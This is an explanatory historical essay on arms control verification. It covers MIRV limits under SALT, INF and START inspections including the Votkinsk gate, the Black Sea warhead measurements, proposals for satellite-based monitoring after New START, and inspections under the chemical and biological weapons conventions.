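The official American explanation was that the two proposals could not be reconciled because of verification. *Special SALT BriefNotes* told American officials that Washington had offered to limit testing and deployment, "essentially the most verifiable activities", and that Moscow had countered with limits on production that nobody could verify. The briefing was right about production. But limits on deployment could be verified only with inspectors, and the briefing did not explain why a test ban needed inspectors too.

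Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger added inspections to the proposed MIRV ban so that Moscow would refuse it. Nixon wanted to satisfy the Senate without giving up the weapon, and had told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". Kissinger's scientific advisers and a presidential committee under John McCloy both concluded that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. McCloy complained to Nixon in June 1970 that the proposal could be criticized as unreasonable.

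The 1972 treaty on missile defences left the Soviet Union with so few interceptors that American missiles no longer needed MIRVs to get through, but the United States kept deploying them. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, explained their value in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California: the 1,710 American missiles allowed under the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons would carry about 5,900 warheads, against about 3,700 on the Soviet side.

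Soviet motives are less clear, because Kieninger worked from American records. The CIA had found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme by June 1969, and the Soviet proposal would have protected that programme. Kieninger concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's halt. Some American doubts about verification were sincere. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird at first thought a MIRV ban was in the American interest, then opposed it because the United States could not reliably monitor Soviet missile defences.

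Both governments probably wanted the weapon more than a ban, but the limits of monitoring made their choice hard to reverse. If either side had been able to count warheads in silos, the two could have reconsidered a ban in 1973, when Kissinger had begun to regret the outcome. By then there was nothing on the American side to monitor from a distance, so a ban would have required inspections, which Moscow still refused.

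### SALT II counts types

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973. Kissinger warned a colleague that equal numbers of MIRVs would create "a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing them on land-based missiles, while the United States would keep the ones it had deployed. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". From 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

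In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford met at Vladivostok and agreed on equal ceilings for a second SALT treaty. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to Aerospace Corporation (2021). The negotiators then needed a way to tell which launchers counted towards the 1,320.

SALT II solved this problem with a counting rule. As the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, the United States argued that nobody could tell how many warheads a missile had once it was in a silo, so any missile of a type tested with MIRVs must count as having them. Officials called the rule "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". It applied to three new Soviet missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which the Soviet Union had tested with both single and multiple warheads. The treaty text, published by the American Presidency Project, defines MIRV launchers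 as those of types "developed and tested" for such missiles. An agreed statement in NTI's *SALT II Text* applies the same idea to all long-range missile launchers, so if one launcher has been tested for such a missile, every launcher of that type counts.

The rule worked because outsiders could use antennas and radars to tell which missiles had flown with MIRVs, and satellites to tell which silos could hold them. If a state kept single warheads on some of its SS-18s, those missiles still counted against its MIRV limit.

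The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how to apply the rule at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaisk. The fields had about 180 silos that looked much alike from above. About 120 held SS-19s, and 60 held older SS-11s without MIRVs. Fred Iklé, the head of the arms control agency, reported to Kissinger in *SALT MIRV Verification* that the Soviet negotiators would accept the type rule everywhere except at these two fields. The United States insisted that a silo that looked like a MIRV silo must count as one. The Soviet Union eventually gave in, and the treaty counted every launcher at both fields as a MIRV launcher.

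Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Mayhew and colleagues list its main limits, each of which sits inside the one above it:

| What each side could have | Limit |
|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| MIRV launchers, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRV launchers on land and at sea | 1,200 |
| MIRV launchers for land-based missiles | 820 |

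The treaty also stopped either side from adding more warheads to a type of land-based missile than it had already tested. That still left plenty of room. The Soviet Union could keep 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each and fill the rest of its 820 places with SS-19s carrying six:

308 × 10 + 512 × 6 = 6,152 warheads

In 1969 the Soviet Union had fewer than 1,200 warheads on its land-based missiles. *Breakout*, a classified draft from about 1976 by William Harris of RAND, described how negotiators were tempted to limit what they could verify, even if other features of the weapons mattered more for stability.

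### Coded telemetry

The type rule depended on watching flight tests, which made the missiles' test signals, or telemetry, valuable. During the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt part of this telemetry. Harris noted that the 1972 agreements banned concealment only where it hindered checks on those agreements, which did not limit warheads.

American officials wanted SALT II to deal with encryption, and the two sides agreed as a compromise that either could encrypt its telemetry except where this would impede verification of the treaty. The treaty did not say who would decide which signals the other side needed. In the early 1980s Soviet officials asked the United States to name the signals it was missing. It refused because the answer would have shown what its antennas could pick up. The problem was more pressing because the 1979 revolution in Iran had closed American listening posts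 near the main Soviet test range. In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the rule on encryption.

The 1991 START treaty ended most of this dispute. Each side agreed to broadcast its telemetry without encryption, with a few exceptions, and to hand over recordings of its test flights. Neither side had to intercept every signal itself any longer to learn what the other's missiles could do.

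### What the delay cost

The two governments exchanged detailed figures for START in September 1990. Set beside the 1969 estimates in the interagency study, they show how much the arsenals grew while the launcher limits held:

| | United States, 1969 | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1969 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, land and sea | 1,710 | 1,672 | about 1,260 | 2,338 |
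| Warheads on those missiles | 1,577 | 8,210 | 1,286 | 9,416 |

The 1969 warhead figures leave out submarine missiles that were not ready for use and count the three warheads of a Polaris A-3 as one, while the 1990 figures assign a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the increase. The American total grew more than fivefold while the number of launchers fell slightly.

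A MIRV ban in 1969 would not have prevented all of this growth, since either side might have built more single-warhead missiles instead. But each extra warhead would then have cost far more and needed its own launcher, which satellites could see and a treaty could limit.

### Inspectors count the warheads

START entered into force in December 1994, 26 years after the first American MIRV test. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but counted most of them by assigning a number to each type of missile. For a new type, Equipo Nizkor's copy of the treaty gives the number as the most warheads it had carried in a flight test. A state might try to cheat by testing a large missile with one warhead and later loading it with more. So for many new missiles the treaty set a minimum based on *throw-weight*, the payload a missile can deliver. If a missile had a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and the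 lightest warhead tested on it weighed 300, the sum would be

0.4 × 4,000 ÷ 300 = 5.3

The missile would count as carrying at least five warheads, even if it had only ever flown with one.

Inspectors could then visit a missile base at short notice, up to ten times a year, and choose a missile. The host had to show that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to it. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, so the inspectors counted covered objects and did not confirm that each was a real warhead.

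The 2010 New START treaty counted the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile, instead of a number assigned to each missile type. The United States had by then decided to put only one warhead on each Minuteman III, so 400 of these missiles counted as 400 warheads rather than the 1,200 they would have under a type rule. But an actual count depends on inspections, since the owner can change the load without changing anything a satellite can see. If one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads, and inspectors picked ten at random in a year, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

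The two countries also agreed to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles in the START II treaty of 1993, but it never entered into force, and both sides abandoned it in 2002. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Now that New START has expired, the two countries can still count each other's silos and follow each other's test flights, but neither has the right to inspect the other's deployed missiles to count their warheads.

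## Mobile missiles, cruise missiles and the turn to inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union first granted each other the right to on-site inspection in a treaty on shorter-range missiles, signed in December 1987. START inspectors used the same right to count warheads in the 1990s. By 1987 the Soviet Union had put many of its missiles on trucks, and both countries had built cruise missiles small enough to hide in a barn. Satellites could photograph both kinds of weapon but could not reliably count them.

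### How each weapon escapes the camera

A silo stays in one place, but a missile launcher on a truck can move between photographs. Suppose a satellite photographs ten launchers at one base on Monday and ten at another on Thursday. There may be twenty launchers, or the first ten may have driven to the second base. A launcher that travels at 40 kilometres an hour for three hours could be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres, much of it forest. A mobile missile has no concrete silo to protect it, so it survives an attack only if the enemy does not know where it is.

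The Soviet SS-20, which entered service in 1976, was the first such missile to cause a crisis. It could reach any city in Western Europe. The SS-25, which could reach the United States, followed in 1985.

A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet aircraft. The American Tomahawk is about six metres long and half a metre wide, and ships, submarines and trucks can all fire it. Nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Monitoring Limits on Sea-Launched Cruise Missiles* (1992) points to a lack of "choke points", the few places that every missile must pass through at some stage in its life and that an observer could watch. Long-range ballistic missiles have such points in their large assembly plants and silos.

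### Early rules for what cameras could see

At the first SALT talks the United States wanted to ban mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the Soviet Union would not agree. The American delegation therefore declared on 20 May 1972 that it would consider deploying them "inconsistent with the objectives" of the Interim Agreement, though this statement did not bind the Soviet Union.

SALT II went a little further, with a protocol that would have barred both sides from deploying mobile intercontinental missiles, and long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, until the end of 1981. The Soviet Union also promised not to build or deploy the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile. The permitted SS-20 consisted of the SS-16's first two stages, so a satellite could not have shown which of the two a launcher held. The Reagan administration later said the Soviet Union had probably broken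 its promise, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous.

Negotiators could limit cruise missiles on aircraft using the counting methods they already had, because bombers are large and based at known airfields. SALT II counted each bomber equipped with cruise missiles of more than 600 kilometres' range against the limit of 1,320 that also covered MIRV launchers, and allowed no more than 20 such missiles on any bomber of an existing type. Bombers equipped for these missiles had to look different from other bombers. The US Air Force added a rounded fairing where the wing met the body of its cruise-missile B-52s so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

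The American position on mobile missiles changed with American plans. In 1979 President Carter approved a scheme to shuttle 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert, with roof openings that would let Soviet satellites check that there were only 200. President Reagan cancelled it. In November 1985 his negotiators proposed banning mobile intercontinental missiles, arguing that nobody could verify a limit on them. By then the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-25, while American mobile missiles were still in development, so the ban would also have restricted the Soviet Union much more than the United States. Washington dropped the proposal in September 1989, on condition that Congress paid for American mobile missiles.

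### The treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Two features of the ban made it easier to verify. The permitted number was zero, so a single SS-20 seen after the elimination deadline was a violation, and inspectors did not have to work out whether the same missile had already been seen elsewhere. The ban also applied whatever warhead a missile carried, so inspectors did not have to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones.

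The two sides first exchanged declarations that listed their missiles, launchers and bases, along with the weight and dimensions of each type. The Soviet Union declared 654 SS-20s. Inspectors then had five kinds of work:

| Inspection | When | What the inspectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the first three months | compared the declared numbers with what was at the bases |
| Elimination | as missiles were destroyed | watched crews burn, blow up, launch or cut up the missiles |
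| Close-out | when a base gave up its missiles | confirmed that the banned activity had ended |
| Short-notice | over 13 years | visited declared sites of their choice |
| Continuous | up to 13 years | watched the gate of one missile factory |

For a short-notice visit, the inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the site. The host had nine hours to take them there and had to stop relevant vehicles from leaving the site before they arrived. Each side had 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Inspectors checked missiles with tape measures and scales, and accepted any reading within 3 per cent of the declared figure. They could recognise an SS-20 launcher by its six axles.

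The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, finishing in May 1991. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear device and keep it. In May 2001 the State Department's International Information Programs office reported that the United States had carried out 540 inspections and its treaty partners 311, a total of 851. Another page from the same office attributes all 851 to the United States, but an earlier tally published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, lists 452 American inspections and 270 foreign ones, which is consistent with the first version.

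Inspectors could visit only the places listed in the declarations. In 1990 the United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria held SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, which the Soviet Union had transferred to them before signing. The treaty bound only the two superpowers. The allied governments destroyed their own missiles between 1991 and 2002 without INF inspectors, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

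### The gate at Votkinsk

The hardest case was the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a similar missile that the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

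The treaty allowed up to 30 Americans to live beside the plant, watch its gate day and night, and patrol its fence, but not to go inside. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look at the missile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and four were SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. Eight openings chosen at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of exposing at least one. To check every missile, the Americans wanted to X-ray the canisters as they left.

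An X-ray of a whole SS-25 would have revealed much more than its type. A memorandum that the two governments signed in December 1989 therefore limited the image to what the comparison needed:

1. The plant gave half an hour's notice of a railcar carrying a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20.
2. The inspectors looked inside the railcar and measured the canister.
3. Soviet staff marked the part of the railcar that the inspectors could X-ray, and could put shielding over the rest.
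4. The inspectors pulled the railcar past the machine, turning on the beam at the first mark and turning it off at the second.
5. The image showed the cylindrical part of the second stage, plus 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. If that part was 3.07 metres long, the missile was an SS-25.

Soviet staff also attached radiation detectors to the railcar to show where the beam had fallen. If it had gone beyond the agreed area, the inspectors had to erase the image and start again, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. The comparison needed little detail. The two second stages differed by 200 millimetres, and the rules for a possible Soviet scanner in the United States allowed a resolution no finer than 10 millimetres.

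The scanner, called CargoScan, did not start working until almost two years after the treaty took effect. In February 1990 Soviet officials questioned its safety and the way it stored images on tape. On 1 March the American commander asked to scan a railcar and the Soviet side refused. The railcar sat in a shed under American observation until 9 March, when Soviet staff removed it and sent out two more without scans. The inspectors had opened the first canister and measured the others by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant. By the end of the month the scanner was running under modified procedures, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

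In return the Soviet Union stationed its own inspectors at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. They checked 400 to 500 vehicles a week, at first with a measuring rod and tape. INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, and the Soviet Union's successors left Magna. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START until that treaty expired in December 2009.

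### Garrisons and open roofs

The INF Treaty could rely on a ban, but START had to allow some mobile intercontinental missiles and count them. It did so by limiting where they could be based. Each group of road-mobile launchers had a garrison of no more than 5 square kilometres, with at most ten launchers based there. A base's launchers could disperse over a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, about the size of Greece. The treaty also capped the warheads on mobile missiles at 1,100. It limited spare mobile missiles to 250 because a hidden stock of spares would have been the easiest route to breakout.

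Each side had to notify the other when it moved launchers between bases or sent them out on a large exercise. Seven times a year, either side could choose one of the other's bases and ask for a display there. The host had to open the roofs of the launcher garages and move the launchers outside, or halfway out, so that the other side could count them by satellite. The INF Treaty had introduced a similar display for long-range mobile missiles.

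Under these rules, verification meant comparing garages with declarations, which was easier than finding every launcher in a forest. If a garrison had ten garages and ten launchers, any unexplained launcher that inspectors or satellites found elsewhere would be suspicious. A secret garrison was still possible, but it would have needed hidden garages, crews, fuel and spare parts, and a source of missiles that American inspectors at Votkinsk would not see. START also required a unique identifying number on every mobile missile, so a missile without a listed number would have been a violation in itself.

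### A warhead in the Black Sea

Inspecting garages and gates could not verify limits on cruise missiles at sea. The Soviet government wanted START to limit these missiles, but the United States, which had many more ships able to carry them, refused. American officials argued that nobody could verify a limit. At the Washington summit of December 1987 they agreed to joint experiments on the problem, but according to Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, they then did nothing.

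The council, which had put seismometers in Kazakhstan three years earlier, arranged an experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead. On 5 July 1989 American and Soviet scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. One of its launch tubes held a cruise missile with a nuclear warhead. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, reported what a portable gamma-ray detector recorded:

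| Position of the detector | Gamma rays counted per second |
|---|---|
| On the loaded tube, above the warhead | 393 |
| On the empty tube beside it | 36 |
| On the deck, about 30 metres away | 11 |

The higher count alone did not prove that the source was a weapon, since a ship may carry other radioactive objects. But the energies of the gamma rays above the warhead matched those emitted by uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

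The detector could probably have identified those materials from about 4 metres away, but not from much farther. Counting all gamma rays was a simpler test, but a longer measurement or a larger detector would not have extended its range, because natural radiation varied by about a factor of two across the ship. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) revisited the experiment in discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite 1,200 miles up carried a warhead. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes a Soviet system that also detected the warhead, using a neutron detector on a helicopter.

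Fetter and colleagues concluded that such measurements do not reveal the details of a warhead's design, but they did reveal something about how the Soviet Union made its bombs. The readings included traces of uranium-232, which does not occur in nature, so the factory must have enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. The owner could have defeated the test by shielding the warhead or moving it to a part of the ship closed to inspectors, though on the *Slava* the crew apparently could not have moved a missile at sea without another ship's crane. The launch tube was also exposed on deck, whereas a missile inside a submarine would be much harder to approach.

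The US government opposed the experiment. The navy's policy was never to confirm or deny that a particular ship had nuclear weapons, and routine inspections would have ended that policy. Cochran suspected that officials feared the results would weaken their position in the START talks. But the Office of Technology Assessment, which was not defending the navy, also found verification difficult. It judged that inspectors might keep track of the missiles on ships from day to day but could not find a secret stockpile or a small number of hidden missiles, and would struggle to detect preparations for loading them.

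The two sides left sea-launched cruise missiles out of START. Instead, each made a politically but not legally binding promise to declare every year how many long-range nuclear ones it planned to deploy, with a ceiling of 880 and no inspections. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President Bush ordered the US navy to withdraw these missiles from its ships and submarines. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a matching promise eight days later. Neither side asked for special monitoring. By then both governments expected to gain little by cheating, and a few hidden missiles would have mattered little beside the thousands of long-range warheads each side kept.

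### Why Moscow admitted inspectors

New instruments do not explain why the INF Treaty inspections began in 1988. The inspectors' scales, tape measures and binoculars were all available in 1963, and their one advanced machine, the Votkinsk scanner, began working only 22 months after the treaty took effect.

Soviet policy on inspection changed after Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In 1986 the Soviet government let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, and in September of that year it accepted inspections of military exercises on its territory under a 35-nation agreement signed in Stockholm. Soon afterwards it agreed in principle to intrusive verification of an INF treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, by July 1987 the Soviet government had accepted data exchanges, observers at the destruction of missiles, and inspections of missile stocks. Gorbachev wanted to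 cut military spending, and he valued the removal of American Pershing IIs from West Germany more than the secrecy of old missile bases.

The United States had proposed the right to inspect any site it suspected. When Soviet inspectors looked likely to receive the same right, American intelligence agencies and defence companies objected because inspections could expose American secrets. Washington then narrowed its demand, which it could do partly because a complete ban needed less checking than a limit.

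Technology still influenced the form of the inspections. Without the restricted X-ray, the Soviet side would have had to open every canister or the Americans would have had to accept checking only a sample. Mobile missiles also gave inspectors a job that satellites could not do, unlike silos in 1972. But inspection had been needed since the SS-20 appeared in 1976, and Soviet politics explains the 12-year wait for the first visits better than the state of the equipment does.

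### The end of the treaties

The INF Treaty failed over a cruise missile. The United States began raising concerns with Russia in 2013 and later identified the missile as the 9M729. By the American account, Russia tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then at less than 500 kilometres from a truck. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a banned missile. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed a canister to foreign officials. The United States did not attend, arguing that a static display could not establish the missile's range. It withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. INF inspections had ended 18 years earlier, but they would not have measured the missile's range either.

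New START, which entered into force in 2011, had fewer checks on mobile missiles than its predecessor, START. It dropped the permanent post at Votkinsk and did not require notice when launchers left on patrol. After inspectors named a base, the host had an hour before it had to stop traffic. American inspectors saw Russian mobile launchers drive out in that hour, according to a former negotiator's account cited in *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025). Bryan Smith, a former congressional intelligence staffer, called New START's verification far less effective than START's in his critique *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020).

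Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. President Putin complained that Americans wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia while still trying to get into its nuclear facilities. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, but the two governments never agreed to do so. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and for the first time since 1972 no agreement limits the American and Russian long-range arsenals. Satellites and sensors were far better by then than in 1988, which is further evidence that the timing of inspections depended on politics.

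### Inspections without inspectors

Morić and Korda, writing for the Federation of American Scientists shortly before the treaty ended, proposed a way to keep its limits without sending anyone into Russia. They call it "cooperative technical means". Each government would declare its forces, as before, and then show selected weapons to the other side's satellites on request:

- *Silos.* The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the lid. American military satellites can distinguish details of about 10 centimetres, probably enough to see whether a missile is inside.
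- *Bombers.* Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch the airfields. An AI program would detect, classify and count the aircraft, and then direct a sharper optical satellite to read codes painted on them.
- *Mobile launchers.* They would carry codes or simple marks while at base, and could cover them on patrol.
- *Warheads.* The host would take the cover off a missile's nose while a satellite passed, so that analysts could count the objects underneath.
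- *Storage sites.* Radar can detect tiny changes in the ground between two passes. Sand or loose chains laid across an access road would show whether a truck had driven over them.

Commercial satellites could do some of this work, which would let a government publish its evidence without revealing what its spy satellites can see. They are already good at finding silos, which take a lot of digging (about 1,100 cubic metres of earth for a single Minuteman silo). Independent researchers found 320 new silos in China in 2021 (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*).

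Morić and Korda argue that experience already supports remote monitoring. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation, the State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But it could not tell whether Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. AI counting is at an earlier stage. Its public demonstration used radar images of one Russian air base from 2020, where nobody was trying to fool the program with dummies.

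The proposal is weakest where satellite monitoring has always been weakest. Analysts cannot tell from satellite images whether an object on a missile's nose is a warhead or a decoy, although a decoy would only add to its owner's count. They also cannot count mobile launchers that never return to a declared base. Morić and Korda accept that cheating would at first be easier than under a treaty with inspectors, but argue that large-scale cheating would still be visible.

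They expect governments to find the plan politically easy to accept because no foreigner would enter a base. But both sides would have to leave more of their forces in the open, which has become riskier. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones, launched from trucks inside Russia, destroyed or damaged long-range bombers parked on several Russian airfields.

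## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors and one without

Chemical weapons poison people with substances such as chlorine, mustard gas or sarin. Biological weapons infect them with organisms such as anthrax bacteria, or poison them with toxins that living things make. Diplomats treated the two as one problem from 1925 until 1971, then dealt with them separately. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a permanent inspectorate that visits private factories worldwide. Inspectors under the American and Soviet missile treaties went only to listed sites in a few countries.

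### From Ypres to two separate treaties

On 22 April 1915 German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. A declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas, but its wording did not cover cylinders. By 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured around a million more.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many governments reserved the right to reply in kind, so it amounted to a promise not to use them first. It also had no procedure for investigating a breach. Italy and Iraq both joined and later broke it. Italy sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian troops in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. UN experts examined the Iranian victims and confirmed the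 use of mustard gas and a nerve agent in March 1984, but the attacks went on until the war ended in 1988. Other governments knew about the attacks and did little to stop them, so detection was not the obstacle in that case.

In the 1960s negotiators in Geneva wanted to ban the weapons themselves. Banning chemical weapons would have required checks on the chemical industry, which the Soviet Union refused, so in 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought them slow and unpredictable, of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and cheap enough for poorer states to copy. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both kinds of weapons until March 1971, when it agreed to deal with them separately.

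Britain's first draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate an alleged biological attack, but the final text left out even that. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention, in force since March 1975, forbids holding agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, but sets no quantities.

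In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Washington assumed that the gain from cheating was small, as it did with the unverified warhead cuts of 2002. Germ weapons did have little value to the United States, but the Soviet military valued them much more highly.

### The programme that grew under the ban

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons work after signing. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and drugs, which hid much of the programme. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce run as high as about 60,000. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was designed to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run.

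From above, such plants looked like drug factories. The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some American scientists found plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson could not investigate there until 1992. It found that on the day of the suspected leak, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory. Identifying the leak had taken 13 years, compared with three weeks for the first Soviet atomic bomb.

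In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, including chambers for testing germs as airborne particles, but their hosts denied working on weapons. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to more visits, which ended within a few years. Russia never opened its military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

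### How the chemical inspections work

The Soviet Union accepted the principle of short-notice chemical inspections in 1987, the year it signed the INF Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, 82 years after the gas attack at Ypres. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Each party first *declares* its weapons, its old weapons plants and the civilian factories that handle relevant chemicals. The convention sorts these chemicals by how useful they are for anything else:

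| Category | Example | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, mustard | almost none; a state may hold at most one tonne in all for research and protection |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, from which mustard can be made | inks and dyes |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, a gas of the First World War | plastics, in very large amounts |
| Other organic chemicals | urea | fertiliser |

*Routine inspections* then check the declarations against the factories. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice at plants in the last two categories. They read production records, look at pipes and tanks, and check for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections a year across roughly 5,000 eligible plants. At that rate inspectors would visit each plant about once every 20 years on average, although they go to the riskier ones more often.

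Inspectors can also take samples. Their portable instrument heats a sample and sends the vapour down a long thin tube, where different substances travel at different speeds. It then breaks each substance into fragments and weighs them, and the pattern of fragments identifies the substance. Inspectors can limit the instrument's library to banned agents and their relatives, so the screen shows nothing about a company's other products. The warhead researchers' information barrier works on the same principle. In serious cases, at least two outside laboratories analyse the samples independently.

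The fourth tool is the *challenge inspection*. Any party can demand one at any site in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, whereas an inspection under the test-ban treaty needs a majority in favour. In a challenge inspection, the accused state may cover equipment or limit which rooms the team enters, and it can keep the team outside the site for up to five days after the first notice. That delay would defeat a search for a mobile missile but matters less with nerve agents, whose traces are hard to remove.

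### What the inspectors caught and missed

Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of these stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023. No other agreement has eliminated the declared stocks of a whole class of weapons under international inspection on this scale.

Inspectors can miss weapons that a country does not declare. Libya declared a stockpile in 2004, but after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 the new government found mustard shells that were not on the list. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed all 40,000 tonnes it had declared. Six months later someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent, Novichok, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The agent was not on the convention's schedules until 2020,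 although the convention's general ban covered it.

Syria is the clearest test of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. It declared some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and shipped them out by mid-2014. According to the Associated Press (2026), Syria said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW had never been able to confirm that this declaration was "accurate and complete", according to the UN record of a Security Council meeting in June 2026. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the government used sarin again in 2017, and that chlorine was used in Douma in 2018.

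The doubts proved right after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. With the new government's help, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, some of the type used at Ghouta. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the declaration ever to be fully accurate.

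So the inspectors had noticed the gaps 12 years earlier but could not resolve them while the government obstructed them. Challenge inspections were meant for such cases, yet no state has ever requested one, in Syria or anywhere else. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that governments do not request these inspections when a great power protects the violator, as Russia protected Assad. The paper therefore proposes that a future inspectorate act on automatic triggers instead of waiting for an accusation. The convention does not allow the OPCW's own staff to start an investigation, as the organization's head reminded members in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General* (2025).

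### Why germs are harder to check

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for war | hundreds or thousands of tonnes | kilograms |
| Stockpile | bunkers of shells and bulk tanks | possibly a few frozen vials |
| Plant | large, with special linings and air-cleaning equipment | ordinary fermenters, as used for vaccines and enzymes |
| Traces | man-made residues that can last for years | organisms that may also live in the local soil |
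| Legal work with the banned agent | very little | vaccine, drug and defence research |
| Company secrets | software can hide them from inspectors | a swab may carry off the valuable strain itself |

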